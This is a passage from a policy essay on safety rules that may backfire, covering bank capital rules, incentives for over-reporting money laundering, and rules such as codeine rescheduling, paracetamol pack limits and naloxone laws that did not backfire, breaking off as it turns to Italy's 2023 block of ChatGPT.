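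*The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) uses regulators' records from 1993 to 2014 to follow large American corporate loans that several lenders fund together. Nonbank lenders, such as investment funds, held about 23 percent of a loan on average. Their share was 3.25 percentage points higher when the banks behind the loan had capital ratios one standard deviation lower. Unexpected details in the US version of Basel III, the accord agreed after the financial crisis, left some banks suddenly short of capital, and these banks also sold loans to nonbanks. The 3.25 points are not an estimate of d, which would require knowing how much of what weak banks sold went to nonbanks and how much to stronger banks.

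Irani and colleagues also found that in 2008, loans with more nonbank funding were less likely to be renewed and fell further in price. The damage was concentrated among nonbanks with fragile funding, such as hedge funds and broker-dealers, while nonbanks with stable funding could buy loans that others were selling. How much the shift to nonbanks raises risk therefore depends heavily on which nonbanks take over the lending. Irani and colleagues take no position on whether the shift was harmful overall, since nonbanks may also have made credit cheaper or spread risk better.

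### Weaker affiliates and private credit

Lending can also move from one part of a company to another. Many American banks belong to holding companies that also own brokers, consumer lenders and other nonbank firms. According to the UCLA Anderson Review's *Bank Holding Companies Meet Higher Capital Requirements By Weakening Their Nonbank Subsidiaries*, about a quarter of all US nonbank assets belong to such companies.

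When Basel III's higher requirements took effect in the United States in 2015, a holding company could strengthen its bank by selling new shares or by taking capital from its other subsidiaries. In *Regulatory Arbitrage Within the Firm* (2026), Nicola Cetorelli and Shohini Kundu find that companies generally took it from their subsidiaries. Their banks built up 5 to 8 percentage points more excess capital than comparable banks without such transfers, but the group's total capital did not change. The nonbank subsidiaries paid larger dividends to their parents, moved into riskier consumer lending and had more late payments on their loans.

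A parent has no legal duty to rescue a nonbank subsidiary, but investors often expect it to, and the parent or bank may have lent the subsidiary money. Cetorelli and Kundu therefore simulated losses at the subsidiaries in *Nonbank Subsidiaries and the Hidden Fragility of Internal Capital Markets Reallocation* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics. If the subsidiaries lost 5 percent of their assets, the average parent would need 18 percent of its excess capital to cover the loss, and more than 4 percent of parents would use up all of theirs. Full support would cost a typical company just under 40 percent of what its bank had gained, and would cost the most exposed companies more than the whole gain.

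In the simulation, the rule's safety benefit is therefore offset at most companies and reversed at a few. This result depends on assumptions about the size of the losses, how much parent companies would help, and how much capital the subsidiaries would need afterward. Cetorelli and Kundu assume the subsidiaries would need capital equal to 40 percent of their assets, far more than banks hold. A lower target would make the rescues cheaper.

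Private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies, is now the form of nonbank lending that gets the most attention. The borrowers are often mid-sized companies that would once have gone to a bank. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 put the market at about $2.1 trillion worldwide in 2023. It judged that the immediate risk to financial stability was limited, mainly because most funds lock up their investors' money for years. But it warned that the loans rarely trade, that their reported values may be out of date, and that funds, their borrowers and their investors may all owe money to banks.

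A fund whose investors' money is locked up cannot suffer the kind of run that destroyed the conduits. If it also borrows little, its loans may be safer for the financial system than the same loans at a bank, which would make k less than 1. That advantage shrinks as funds borrow more from banks or let investors withdraw more easily. The growth of private credit may also overstate how much lending moved out of banks, because some of these loans might never have been made if banks had been the only lenders.

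### A bad idea or a bad design?

Defenders of capital requirements reply that the rules made banks stronger, and that the conduits were a fault in the rules' design. Good evidence supports the first claim. Cetorelli and Kundu found that after 2015 banks had more capital, better loans and lower losses. Banks also shifted toward cash and securities, although critics had predicted that they would take more risk to make up for the cost of extra capital, as the insured state banks of the 1910s did. Large banks kept lending when the pandemic struck in 2020, but that was a weak test because government aid to households and companies prevented many losses.

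Silicon Valley Bank failed even though it met its capital requirement. Its securities had low risk weights because most were government-backed. Those weights reflected the small chance of default but not the danger from higher interest rates. The 1988 accord dealt almost entirely with default risk, and later versions never fully corrected this.

The Spanish and Portuguese rules are the best evidence that the design was at fault, since they kept the 8 percent requirement but removed the reward for using conduits. Basel III reduces another problem, the kind of leak that Aiyar and colleagues measured. When a country temporarily raises requirements to cool a lending boom, other member countries are supposed to apply the increase to their own banks' lending there. Reclassifying foreign branches would not be enough, because a companion article by Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found that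 lending also moved between parts of the same banking group.

Banks can still find ways around better-designed rules. They responded to the new accounting standard with notes that absorbed almost no risk, and to Basel III by taking capital from their own affiliates. Each time, they exploited a boundary, such as that between a loan and a guarantee or between a bank and its sister company, where the required capital changed much more than the risk did. Regulators can narrow such gaps but are unlikely to find them all in advance.

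Strong evidence, including an estimate of the displaced share, supports the claim that capital rules moved risk to places with less protection. The claim that they increased total risk stays in the middle grade because no study has compared the conduits' losses with the losses banks would have suffered on all their other lending if they had been allowed to hold less capital.

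## Money-laundering reports and the incentive to over-report

Money laundering means moving the proceeds of crime so that they appear legal. Police can't watch every account, so governments require banks to report suspicious activity. But a bank that reports too many innocent customers makes the guilty ones harder to find, which can make the rules less effective.

US banks have long had to report every cash transaction above $10,000. Criminals responded by splitting large deposits into smaller ones, and in 1996 the government added the suspicious activity report, which a bank files on anything it finds suspicious. Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that regulators left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not learn exactly what to avoid. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that shares them with investigators.

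Regulators can fine a bank heavily if prosecutors later prove that it handled criminal money without reporting it. AmSouth Bank paid $50 million. But a bank pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer, and US law shields it from lawsuits over the report. Filling in a report takes a compliance officer half an hour to three hours. Regulators would struggle to punish useless reports, because nobody can reconstruct how suspicious a transaction looked to the bank at the time.

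### How higher fines can make reports less useful

In Takáts's model, a transaction has a small chance of being money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor it and then gets a signal, high or low, that is usually right. If the bank files a report, the government learns that the bank was suspicious but not how suspicious. The government investigates reported and unreported transactions with different intensity, and fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report. A bank that has seen its signal files a report when

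q · I · F > c

Here q is the probability of laundering given the signal, I is the chance that the government would uncover it without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of reporting. The bank therefore reports any transaction for which q exceeds c/(I·F), and a higher fine lowers that threshold.

If the fine is too low, the bank doesn't monitor transactions. If it is moderate, the bank monitors them and reports only those that look highly suspicious. If it is very high, the bank reports everything, so the government no longer learns anything from a report. The government then catches no more laundering than it would without reports, although the bank still pays for monitoring and paperwork.

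The following numbers are invented. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are laundering. Laundering accounts for 500 of the 1,000 transactions that look very suspicious, 300 of the 9,000 that look mildly suspicious, and 200 of the 90,000 that look normal. Each report costs $100, and the government has a 10 percent chance of uncovering unreported laundering. Investigators can examine 1,000 cases, which they pick at random from the reports, or from all transactions if there are no reports.

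| Fine for each missed case | What the bank reports | Reports | Laundering found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $2,000 | Nothing | 0 | 10 |
| $2,000 to $30,000 | Very suspicious transactions | 1,000 | 500 |
| $30,000 to $450,000 | Mildly suspicious ones too | 10,000 | 80 |
| Over $450,000 | Everything | 100,000 | 10 |

Takáts uses the model to make two unusual recommendations. Fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder and banks will already have more reason to fear missing a case. The government should also consider charging banks a fee for each report. If reporting costs far less than monitoring, any fine large enough to make a bank monitor also makes it report everything, so only a fee can solve the problem.

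Technology that makes reports cheaper would have the opposite effect of a fee. Large Dutch banks expect to cut about 2,600 jobs in their anti-laundering departments as AI takes over routine work, according to DutchNews' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026). Investigators can also use software to sort reports, so the net effect is uncertain. Takáts notes that the same incentive affects auditors and companies that write product warnings. It could also affect AI developers who must report incidents by a deadline.

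The model assumes that banks are honest informants who need only the right incentives. If some banks knowingly profit from criminal customers, lower fines could make them more willing to do so.

### Filings and their use in the United States

Reports from US banks and similar institutions rose from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007, according to *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009). FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that filings by all types of firms reached 4.8 million that year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. FinCEN imposed three penalties in fiscal year 2025, totaling more than $1.3 billion.

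Takáts found that federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, even though fines and reports kept rising and estimates of the amount laundered were stable. In 2005 FinCEN warned that banks increasingly believed they should file "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious." Both the decline and the warning fit the model, but prosecutions may have fallen for other reasons, such as the shift of federal investigators to terrorism cases after 2001.

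The share of reports that investigators use is hard to determine because FinCEN publishes how many investigations involve reports, but not how many reports lead to investigations. In 88.6 percent of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one bank filing, including routine cash reports. Only 11.7 percent of the investigations began with a filing. FinCEN's figures for five FBI programs add up to about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that named people under investigation, or 0.4 percent of the year's total. The true share is higher, because other agencies use the reports and some become useful years later.

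These figures suggest that investigators mostly search the reports for names they already have. Extra reports do little harm to such searches and may even help. Their main harm is that they make it harder to spot suspects nobody was looking for.

Pressure on banks can also produce better information. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. The model predicts this result when pressure is initially too weak.

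### The Netherlands under small fines and large ones

Unger and van Waarden compared the United States with the Netherlands, where the maximum fine for failing to report was €150,000 and most fines were €11,250 or less. Dutch reports, excluding those from money-transfer companies, halved between 2005 and 2007 to about 25,000. Banks filed 5,900 of them, and the Dutch financial intelligence unit judged 48 percent of the banks' reports suspicious enough to pass on. Dutch convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. From 2002 to 2007, the Netherlands convicted roughly 12 to 15 people a year per million inhabitants, compared with about three in US federal courts.

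Small fines were only one possible cause. In 2005 the Netherlands also raised the threshold above which banks had to report certain transactions automatically, from €10,000 to €15,000. Dutch analysts could check reports against police, tax and bank records, which made each report more useful. Laundering had become a separate crime only in 2001, so the number of convictions started low. Unger and van Waarden attribute the contrast to the whole legal system, and doubt that the United States could fix over-reporting just by cutting fines.

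The Dutch exception did not last. Regulators later imposed large fines on several banks, and about one in five Dutch bank employees now works on anti-laundering checks. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Executive summary* (2026) reports that banks' filings rose from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024, about 90 times the number in 2007. This increase is better evidence for the model than the comparison with the United States, because Dutch legal culture probably changed much less than the fines did.

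Across all Dutch firms, the share of reported transactions that the intelligence unit declares suspicious fell from 21 percent in 2007 to about 3 percent in 2025. In 2025 the unit received more than 3 million reports and declared 92,043 transactions suspicious, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026). The totals are hard to interpret because about half of the reported transactions had no direct link to the Netherlands, and some firms file one report where others file a hundred.

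Fear of fines explains only part of the dilution, because 60 percent of the 2025 reports were required by fixed rules, such as one covering credit card payments above €15,000. These reports accounted for only about 13 percent of the transactions declared suspicious, so a report based on someone's actual suspicion was about ten times as likely to be useful by this measure. The intelligence unit says the automatic reports can still add detail to investigations already under way.

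### Customers whom banks drop

Besides reporting a risky customer, a bank can refuse to serve one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bank earns $200 a year from each of 1,000 small money-transfer businesses. One of them launders money, and the bank has a 30 percent chance of a $1 million fine for missing it. The expected fine is $300 per customer, which is more than the bank earns from each, so it does better by closing all 1,000 accounts unless it can cheaply find the launderer.

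Dutch banks have tightened their rules for accepting and dropping customers, according to DNB, the country's central bank. The Court of Audit found that religious institutions, particularly mosques and churches with mainly foreign congregations, often reported intrusive checks. Some customers could not open an account, lost the one they had or could not send money abroad. The auditors also found indications of discrimination.

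Whole countries can lose access to banking in the same way. In a 2025 review of the evidence, Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter write that financial institutions commonly cut ties with some low-income countries. They give the example of South Sudan, which struggles to get international finance because it cannot meet the global standards. The Global Anticorruption Blog summarizes their review in *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025).

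People without bank accounts may turn to cash or informal transfer networks, which usually leave no proper paper trail. Police then can no longer trace their payments, whether honest or criminal. University of Colorado Boulder's *Research sheds light unintended consequences money laundering regulations* (2026) describes work by the economist Alessandro Peri and co-authors on how rules in one part of the world can cause laundering to take hold elsewhere and in other forms. Launderers also adapt to rules by splitting cash deposits. But no one has reliably estimated how much money has moved to less visible channels, so the displaced share and the hazard ratio are unknown.

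### The charge of security theater

Critics say the system costs a great deal and achieves almost nothing. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that it affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and that compliance costs are more than 100 times the money recovered. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the amounts behind this estimate: authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals generate each year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol cites a 2011 United Nations estimate of 0.2 percent in an article for interest.co.nz. He accepts that the data are too poor for a definitive result, but even if the system were ten times as effective as he estimates, it would still miss about 99 percent of criminal money.

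Defenders of laundering controls can reply that seizures are the wrong measure. The controls may prevent crimes by making the profits harder to spend, just as a lock protects a house mainly by deterring burglars rather than catching them. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, asks whether the target is laundering itself or the crimes that produce the money. If it is the crimes, a low seizure rate doesn't settle whether the controls work.

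If reporting deterred laundering by making it harder, launderers should charge criminals more for it, but Nazzari and Reuter found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. They did find that reports help police build cases against drug traffickers, smugglers and other criminals, so calling the entire system security theater goes too far. The label fits the defensive reports that banks file only to protect themselves, which take up staff time that could be spent looking for real laundering.

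### US reforms in 2025 and 2026

The US government has begun to reduce the pressure to over-report. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal bank regulators told banks they do not have to document a decision not to file a report. In April 2026, FinCEN and three bank regulators proposed that banks focus on higher-risk customers, and the Federal Reserve made a matching proposal in July. Under the proposals, regulators would pursue "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

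In Takáts's terms, this would lower the expected fine for a single missed report. Regulators would still punish serious misconduct, which partly addresses the worry about dishonest banks. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, a record for a broker-dealer, for willful violations. None of the proposals Morrison Foerster describes includes a reporting fee.

A joint statement in September 2026 confirmed that banks can ask customers about suspicious transactions and explain why they have restricted an account, as long as they don't reveal that a report exists. This may help innocent customers, because a bank that can ask where the money came from has less reason to file a report or close the account just to be safe.

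Other changes reduce the information the government collects. In August 2026, FinCEN made permanent a March 2025 exemption that frees American companies from reporting who owns them. In October it dropped a proposed rule on cryptocurrency mixers, services that pool users' coins to hide who paid whom, as Pape (2026) reports in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*. It also dropped a 2020 proposal on cryptocurrency wallets that users control themselves. These decisions save businesses money but do not make banks' reports more selective. On November 17, FinCEN proposed to ease banks' checks on their customers by writing an existing exemption into the rules, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026).

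The latest count of filings ends in September 2025, too early to show whether the new approach reduces over-reporting.

The claim that reporting rules dilute information has middle-grade evidence. The Dutch figures and FinCEN's own warnings support it well, although fixed thresholds contribute to the dilution along with fines. The claim that the rules have increased crime is untested. In the worst case of Takáts's model, reports are useless and the government catches as much laundering as it would with no reports. Over-reporting can therefore cancel the benefit of the rules, but it cannot by itself make laundering more common than it would be without them. The rules would increase laundering only if something else also happened, such as criminals moving large sums into channels that police cannot see, or investigators becoming so busy with useless reports that they neglect better leads.

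## Rules that did not backfire, and what sets them apart

A list of rules that increased risk cannot show how often safety rules do so. Someone looking for failures could fill a book with ten examples whether ten or 500 of a country's 1,000 safety rules had backfired. Failures are also easier to find than successes, because a rule that backfires produces victims and news stories, while nobody can name the people a successful rule saved. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to pick rules without knowing how they turned out and then follow all of them.

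*The impact of codeine rescheduling on non-opioid analgesic use* cites a global review that found tighter restrictions can reduce use of a medicine, but people commonly use more of something else instead. Substitution is therefore a normal response and does not by itself mean a rule backfired.

Comparing rules that backfired with rules that did not is still useful. Medical researchers make a similar comparison in case-control studies, between people who have a disease and people who don't. Such a study cannot show how common the disease is, but it can suggest what causes it. Here, rules that were predicted to backfire but did not, or whose backfiring is disputed, can serve as the healthy group.

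### The perversity thesis

People have predicted for centuries that reforms would backfire. The economist Albert Hirschman called this argument the perversity thesis, the claim that a reform will achieve the opposite of its aim, in his 1988 lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, which he later expanded into the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He separates it from the futility thesis, that a reform will change nothing, and the jeopardy thesis, that it will endanger some earlier achievement. In these terms, Peltzman's claim that drivers cancelled the benefit of car safety rules was a futility argument.

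Edmund Burke predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution's promise of equality would end in rule by an oligarchy. Critics of poor relief in England said it created poverty by rewarding idleness, and Charles Murray said much the same about American welfare in 1984. Hirschman found this argument, that a reform produces the opposite of what it intends, in every period he examined.

An argument can be popular and still be right, as Burke largely was about France, so Hirschman gives separate reasons for thinking that true reversals are rare. First, side effects usually cancel only part of a policy's benefit. He thought seat belts might make some drivers careless but would probably not raise total deaths, and later evidence supports him. Second, some policies provoke little response. For example, people are unlikely to blind themselves to qualify for a disability payment. Third, policymakers who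 revise a policy repeatedly can notice a perverse effect and correct it, but this reason is weak when the harm stays hidden, as it did with export-grade encryption.

Mistaken belief in a perverse effect can do harm too. In 1834 the British Parliament accepted the argument that poor relief encouraged idleness, and replaced it with workhouses harsh enough to deter people from asking for help. Hirschman investigated a Colombian land reform of 1936. According to local accounts, it had led landowners to evict the tenants it was meant to help, but he concluded from the historical record that it had achieved several useful things.

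In a later essay for The American Prospect, Hirschman describes a memorandum listing ways that fathers might respond if the government deducted child support from their wages, such as working off the books or moving to another state. He notes that imagining these responses reveals very little about how often they would occur. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) concludes that claims that recent reforms backfire are sometimes supported by evidence but are often speculation.

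A critic with a sound argument that a rule will backfire can name what people will do instead, give evidence of how many will do it and how dangerous it is, and count the harm wherever it appears. The critic also makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Researchers studying OxyContin met this standard because they identified heroin as the substitute and checked total overdose deaths. Critics of Australia's codeine restrictions also named the substitutes they feared, so researchers could test the prediction.

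### Codeine in Australia

Codeine is an opioid found in painkillers and cough medicines. Australians could once buy low-strength products, with up to 15 milligrams per tablet, from a pharmacy without a prescription. In December 2016 the government announced that this would end, and the change took effect in February 2018. According to The New Daily (2019), some people feared that patients who now had to see a doctor would ask for stronger codeine, or for oxycodone or morphine.

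In *Codeine use and harms in Australia*, Cairns, Schaffer and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of a measure before and after a change. They analyzed national codeine sales and calls about intentional opioid overdoses to the New South Wales poisons center, which takes about half of Australia's poisoning calls. They excluded the 13 months before the change, when doctors and customers might already have been adjusting.

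| Measure | Immediate change | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Calls about all codeine products | −50.8% | −79.0% to −22.6% |
| Calls about high-strength codeine | −37.2% | −82.3% to +8.0% |
| Calls about other opioids | −4.4% | −33.3% to +24.4% |
| Calls about all opioids | −35.8% | −51.2% to −20.4% |
| Sales of low-strength codeine | −87.3% | −88.5% to −85.9% |
| Sales of high-strength codeine | −4.0% | −19.6% to +14.6% |

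The estimates for the substitutes are imprecise, so calls about other opioids could have risen by as much as 24 percent. But calls about opioids overall fell by at least a fifth, so any switching offset only part of the benefit. The comparison covered pharmaceutical opioids, according to the University of Sydney's *Codeine misuse in Australia reduced by prescription-only changes* (2019), so it would have missed people switching to heroin.

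Hospital records show a similar pattern. Harris, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Rescheduling codeine‐containing analgesics reduced codeine‐related hospital presentations*, found that codeine poisonings at one Brisbane hospital fell from 163 to 77 in the year after the change, while poisonings with other opioids went from 185 to 178. Poisonings of all kinds rose by 281, so some people may have switched to non-opioid drugs. But this rise was more than three times the fall in codeine cases, so most of it must have had another cause. There were too few deaths to compare.

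Doctors did prescribe codeine to more patients at first. Cangadis‐Douglass, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of codeine rescheduling on prescribing of codeine and other opioids*, studied 464 clinics in Victoria. The number of patients prescribed codeine rose by about 76 per 10,000 relative to other opioids, then fell back to its earlier level over two years. Prescribing of other opioids did not change significantly. There is good evidence that the restriction reduced poisonings without pushing people to stronger medicines, although it covers calls, sales and hospital visits better than deaths.

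### Paracetamol packs in Britain

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is a common painkiller that can destroy the liver in overdose. In September 1998 the United Kingdom limited packs to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies. People could still buy several packs. Because they could also use another drug, the government restricted aspirin at the same time.

*Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, by Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, compared deaths in England and Wales up to 2009 with a projection of the trend before the law. It estimated that there were 43 percent fewer deaths than projected, or about 765 fewer over 11 years. Adjusting for trends in other poisonings and in suicide generally hardly changed the result.

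An earlier study questioned whether the law caused the fall in deaths. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, found that the death rate dropped by 2.69 per million after the law, from a peak of 8.8 per million in 1997. But deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell in a similar way, so the drop could have been part of a wider decline. Aspirin is a poor comparison because the law restricted it too, but antidepressants are a better one because they needed a prescription both before and after. Buckley and Gunnell (2007) replied in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* that average annual deaths had fallen from 212 to 154, and said readers might be puzzled by Morgan and colleagues' doubts.

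Neither side's data suggest that the pack-size limits backfired. Deaths from other drugs and methods fell, when they should have risen if many people had switched to them. Hawton's earlier study, *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, found more ibuprofen overdoses, but with little or no effect on deaths. However, *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* notes that the improvements in England and Wales did not appear in Scotland.

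One likely reason people did not switch is that many overdoses are impulsive. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* describes interviews in which most people said they had decided quickly, and they often used tablets already at home. Smaller packs leave fewer tablets in the house at that moment. Overdoses remain very common, with an estimated 50,000 hospital visits a year in England for paracetamol alone.

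### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. After a conference at Asilomar in California, the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the others to one of four levels of laboratory containment, according to the estimated danger. Scientists with federal funding had to follow them, and companies generally did so voluntarily.

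Many biologists warned that strict rules would push the research abroad or into industry, and at least one important project did move. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert went to a maximum-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England to try to clone the human insulin gene, because it had no suitable laboratory at home. The move did not make the experiment riskier, since the English laboratory was built for much more dangerous work. Britain and other European countries had also adopted their own controls, so scientists could not easily escape regulation by leaving the United States.

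The feared exodus did not happen. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA research for several months in 1976 and then regulated it by local law, yet the city later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology.

The guidelines may not have prevented much harm either. Experiments suggested that the original fears were exaggerated. In one, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The government began to relax the guidelines substantially in 1979. Nobody has counted how many projects the guidelines displaced, so the argument that they did not increase risk relies on the historical record.

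### Naloxone access laws

By 2017 every US state had made naloxone, the opioid overdose antidote, easier to get, for example by letting pharmacists supply it without a prescription for a particular patient. Critics feared that people would take more risks with opioids because the antidote was easier to get.

*The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee 2018) compared places before and after their states passed naloxone access laws, which took effect at different times. In cities, opioid-related emergency visits rose 15 percent and opioid-related theft rose 30 percent, with no average change in opioid deaths. In the Midwest, deaths rose 14 percent. Deaths increased more where drug treatment was scarce. Doleac and Mukherjee again found more emergency visits and theft, and no measurable fall in deaths, in the version they published in 2022, *The Effects of Naloxone Access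 Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*.

Emergency visits can rise without people taking more risk, because someone saved by naloxone may go to a hospital instead of dying, and may overdose again later. Doleac and Mukherjee accept that they cannot separate this effect from riskier behavior. The average result for deaths is therefore more important, and it would mean that riskier behavior canceled out the lives saved, not that it increased deaths overall.

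Rees, Sabia and colleagues found in *With a Little Help from My Friends* (2019) that naloxone laws cut opioid deaths by 9 to 10 percent, though the benefit seemed to come from states that acted before 2011. Doleac and Mukherjee, who reached a different result, argue that their estimate is more precise because they used monthly, local data and controlled for more policies.

In *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, Alexeev (2026) reported that the study used incorrect dates for the naloxone laws, invalid statistical tests and internet search data whose origin he could not verify. After correcting these problems, he found that the laws did not increase emergency admissions. In Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, he called the result "a very precise zero". His finding removes one of the main pieces of evidence that the laws encouraged riskier drug use,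 but it does not show how many lives they saved.

Naloxone laws are hard to evaluate because every state eventually passed one, often together with other measures. Rudolph, Gimbrone and colleagues (2021), in *When effects cannot be estimated*, note that 31 percent of states passed their naloxone law in the same year as a law shielding people who call for help at an overdose from prosecution. They estimate that if every state had passed its naloxone law a year later, there would have been 1.51 more deaths per 100,000 people in 2018, with an interval from 0.16 fewer to 3.18 more. They offer this estimate as an illustration of their method, not as a causal finding.

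A common kind of regression can even get the direction of a policy's effect wrong. It assumes that the effect stays the same over time, and it compares states that adopt the policy later with states that already have it. If the policy saves more lives each year, the early states keep improving, which can make the policy look harmful in the later ones. Kung, Martin and Lok (2026) demonstrate this in *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* with homicide prosecutions of people who supplied fatal drugs. One such regression implied that the prosecutions raised overdose deaths by 6 percent, while a model that let the effect vary over time implied an average fall of 26 percent from the same data. Doleac and Mukherjee also used a regression that compares states adopting a policy at different times, so their results could have this problem, although nobody has shown that they do.

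Evidence about individuals avoids some of these difficulties. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) followed 189 people in Melbourne who injected drugs and received naloxone training. After adjustment for other changes in their lives, the estimate was that they injected 9 percent less often after the training, with an interval from 31 percent less to 20 percent more. Even a 20 percent increase would raise deaths only if naloxone cut the risk of dying per injection by less than about 17 percent.

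Users may also have a strong reason not to rely on naloxone. In *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, people who had been revived with naloxone described severe withdrawal symptoms that they would go to great lengths to avoid. All participants denied that having naloxone available led them to take more risks, though people may not report such behavior accurately.

Most of the evidence is against the claim that naloxone laws increased total deaths, but the claim is still disputed. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found that deaths from heroin, cocaine and synthetic opioids rose after naloxone laws. However, many states passed these laws just as fentanyl was spreading, which could also explain the rise.

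### The cases compared

The grades in the table apply to the claim that a rule increased risk. Some rules have two grades because a loss or a shift is better documented than its effect on safety.

| Rule | Mechanism | What moved or was lost | Effect on total harm, and strength of the evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption export limits | Lost protection, displacement | Strong encryption at home, some sales to foreign firms | Unknown; the weakness is well measured, but there are no known victims | Middle |
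| Mandatory wiretap access | Lost protection | Security of calls and of surveillance records | Unknown; intrusions are confirmed, but their cost is secret | Middle |
| Select agent rules | Lost protective work | Research per dollar, some microbe collections | Unknown; the research loss is fairly well measured | Middle for lost research, lowest for danger |
| Gain-of-function limits | Displacement, lost protective work | 40 suspended projects, no confirmed moves abroad | Unknown; weak evidence | Middle for lost research, lowest for danger |
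| Crush-resistant OxyContin | Displacement | Misuse moved to heroin, later fentanyl | Little change at first, then an increase; strong on direction, weaker on size | Highest |
| Stricter hydrocodone schedule | Displacement | Some opioid sales moved online | Unknown; good evidence on sales only | Middle |
| Synthetic drug bans | Displacement | Sellers moved from nitazenes to orphines, perhaps from xylazine to medetomidine | Unknown; moderate evidence of the first shift | Middle for nitazenes, lowest for xylazine |
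| State deposit insurance | Risk compensation | Deposits moved to banks that took more risk | Increase; very strong on risk, fairly good on failures | Highest |
| Bank capital rules | Regulatory arbitrage | Lending moved to conduits, foreign branches and nonbanks | Unknown; strong evidence of displacement | Middle |
| Money-laundering reports | Perverse compliance incentive | Useful reports became harder to find | Unknown; good evidence of dilution | Middle for dilution, lowest for crime |
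| Prescription-only codeine | Predicted displacement | A brief rise in codeine prescriptions | Decrease in poisonings; good evidence | Tested, not supported |
| Smaller paracetamol packs | Predicted displacement | Some overdoses moved to ibuprofen | Decrease in deaths; fairly good, but the cause is disputed | Tested, not supported |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Predicted displacement | At least one project moved abroad | Probably little effect; historical evidence | Lowest |
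| Naloxone access laws | Predicted risk compensation | No consistent increase in drug use | Probably a decrease or no change; disputed | Tested, disputed |

### Why some rules backfired and others did not

These are too few cases to prove what makes a rule backfire, but several differences fit the outcomes. One is whether a close substitute was easy to get. Heroin was a close substitute for crushed OxyContin, and the new pill did the least good where heroin was easy to buy. By contrast, Australians who wanted something stronger than low-dose codeine had to persuade a doctor. Britain restricted aspirin too, which made the closest substitute for paracetamol harder to get.

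A rule that pushes people toward a close substitute does little damage if the substitute is safer. People who switched from paracetamol to ibuprofen usually survived an overdose, while those who switched from opioid pills to heroin, and later to fentanyl, faced a much greater risk of death.

Users also differ in how hard they will look for a way around a rule. Someone dependent on opioids may search for days and accept great danger. Someone who buys codeine for a headache may take a different painkiller, and a person in a brief crisis may not look for a second shop. Banks and drug dealers persist because a workaround earns them money every time they use it.

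Rules are easier to evade when they target a proxy for the hazard. A pack limit reduces the amount of a dangerous drug in the house, which is close to the hazard itself. Bank risk weights are a much looser measure of danger, so banks could use the conduits to get around them. Targeting the hazard itself is not enough, though. The new OxyContin did so, and people still switched to heroin.

Finally, it matters who bears the loss. Drug users risk their own lives, which gives them a reason for caution that the owners of insured banks lacked. That danger does more to prevent risk compensation than displacement, since the people who switched to heroin faced it too. Addiction can also overpower a person's fear of harm, and people whose risks fall on strangers may have little fear at all.

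## Signs of the same effects in AI rules

Most AI rules are too new to have produced the kind of data that researchers used to study OxyContin or state deposit insurance. The clearest measurement so far comes from a four-week block that an Italian regulator imposed to protect privacy.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had launched four months earlier. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing so much personal data to train its AI. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

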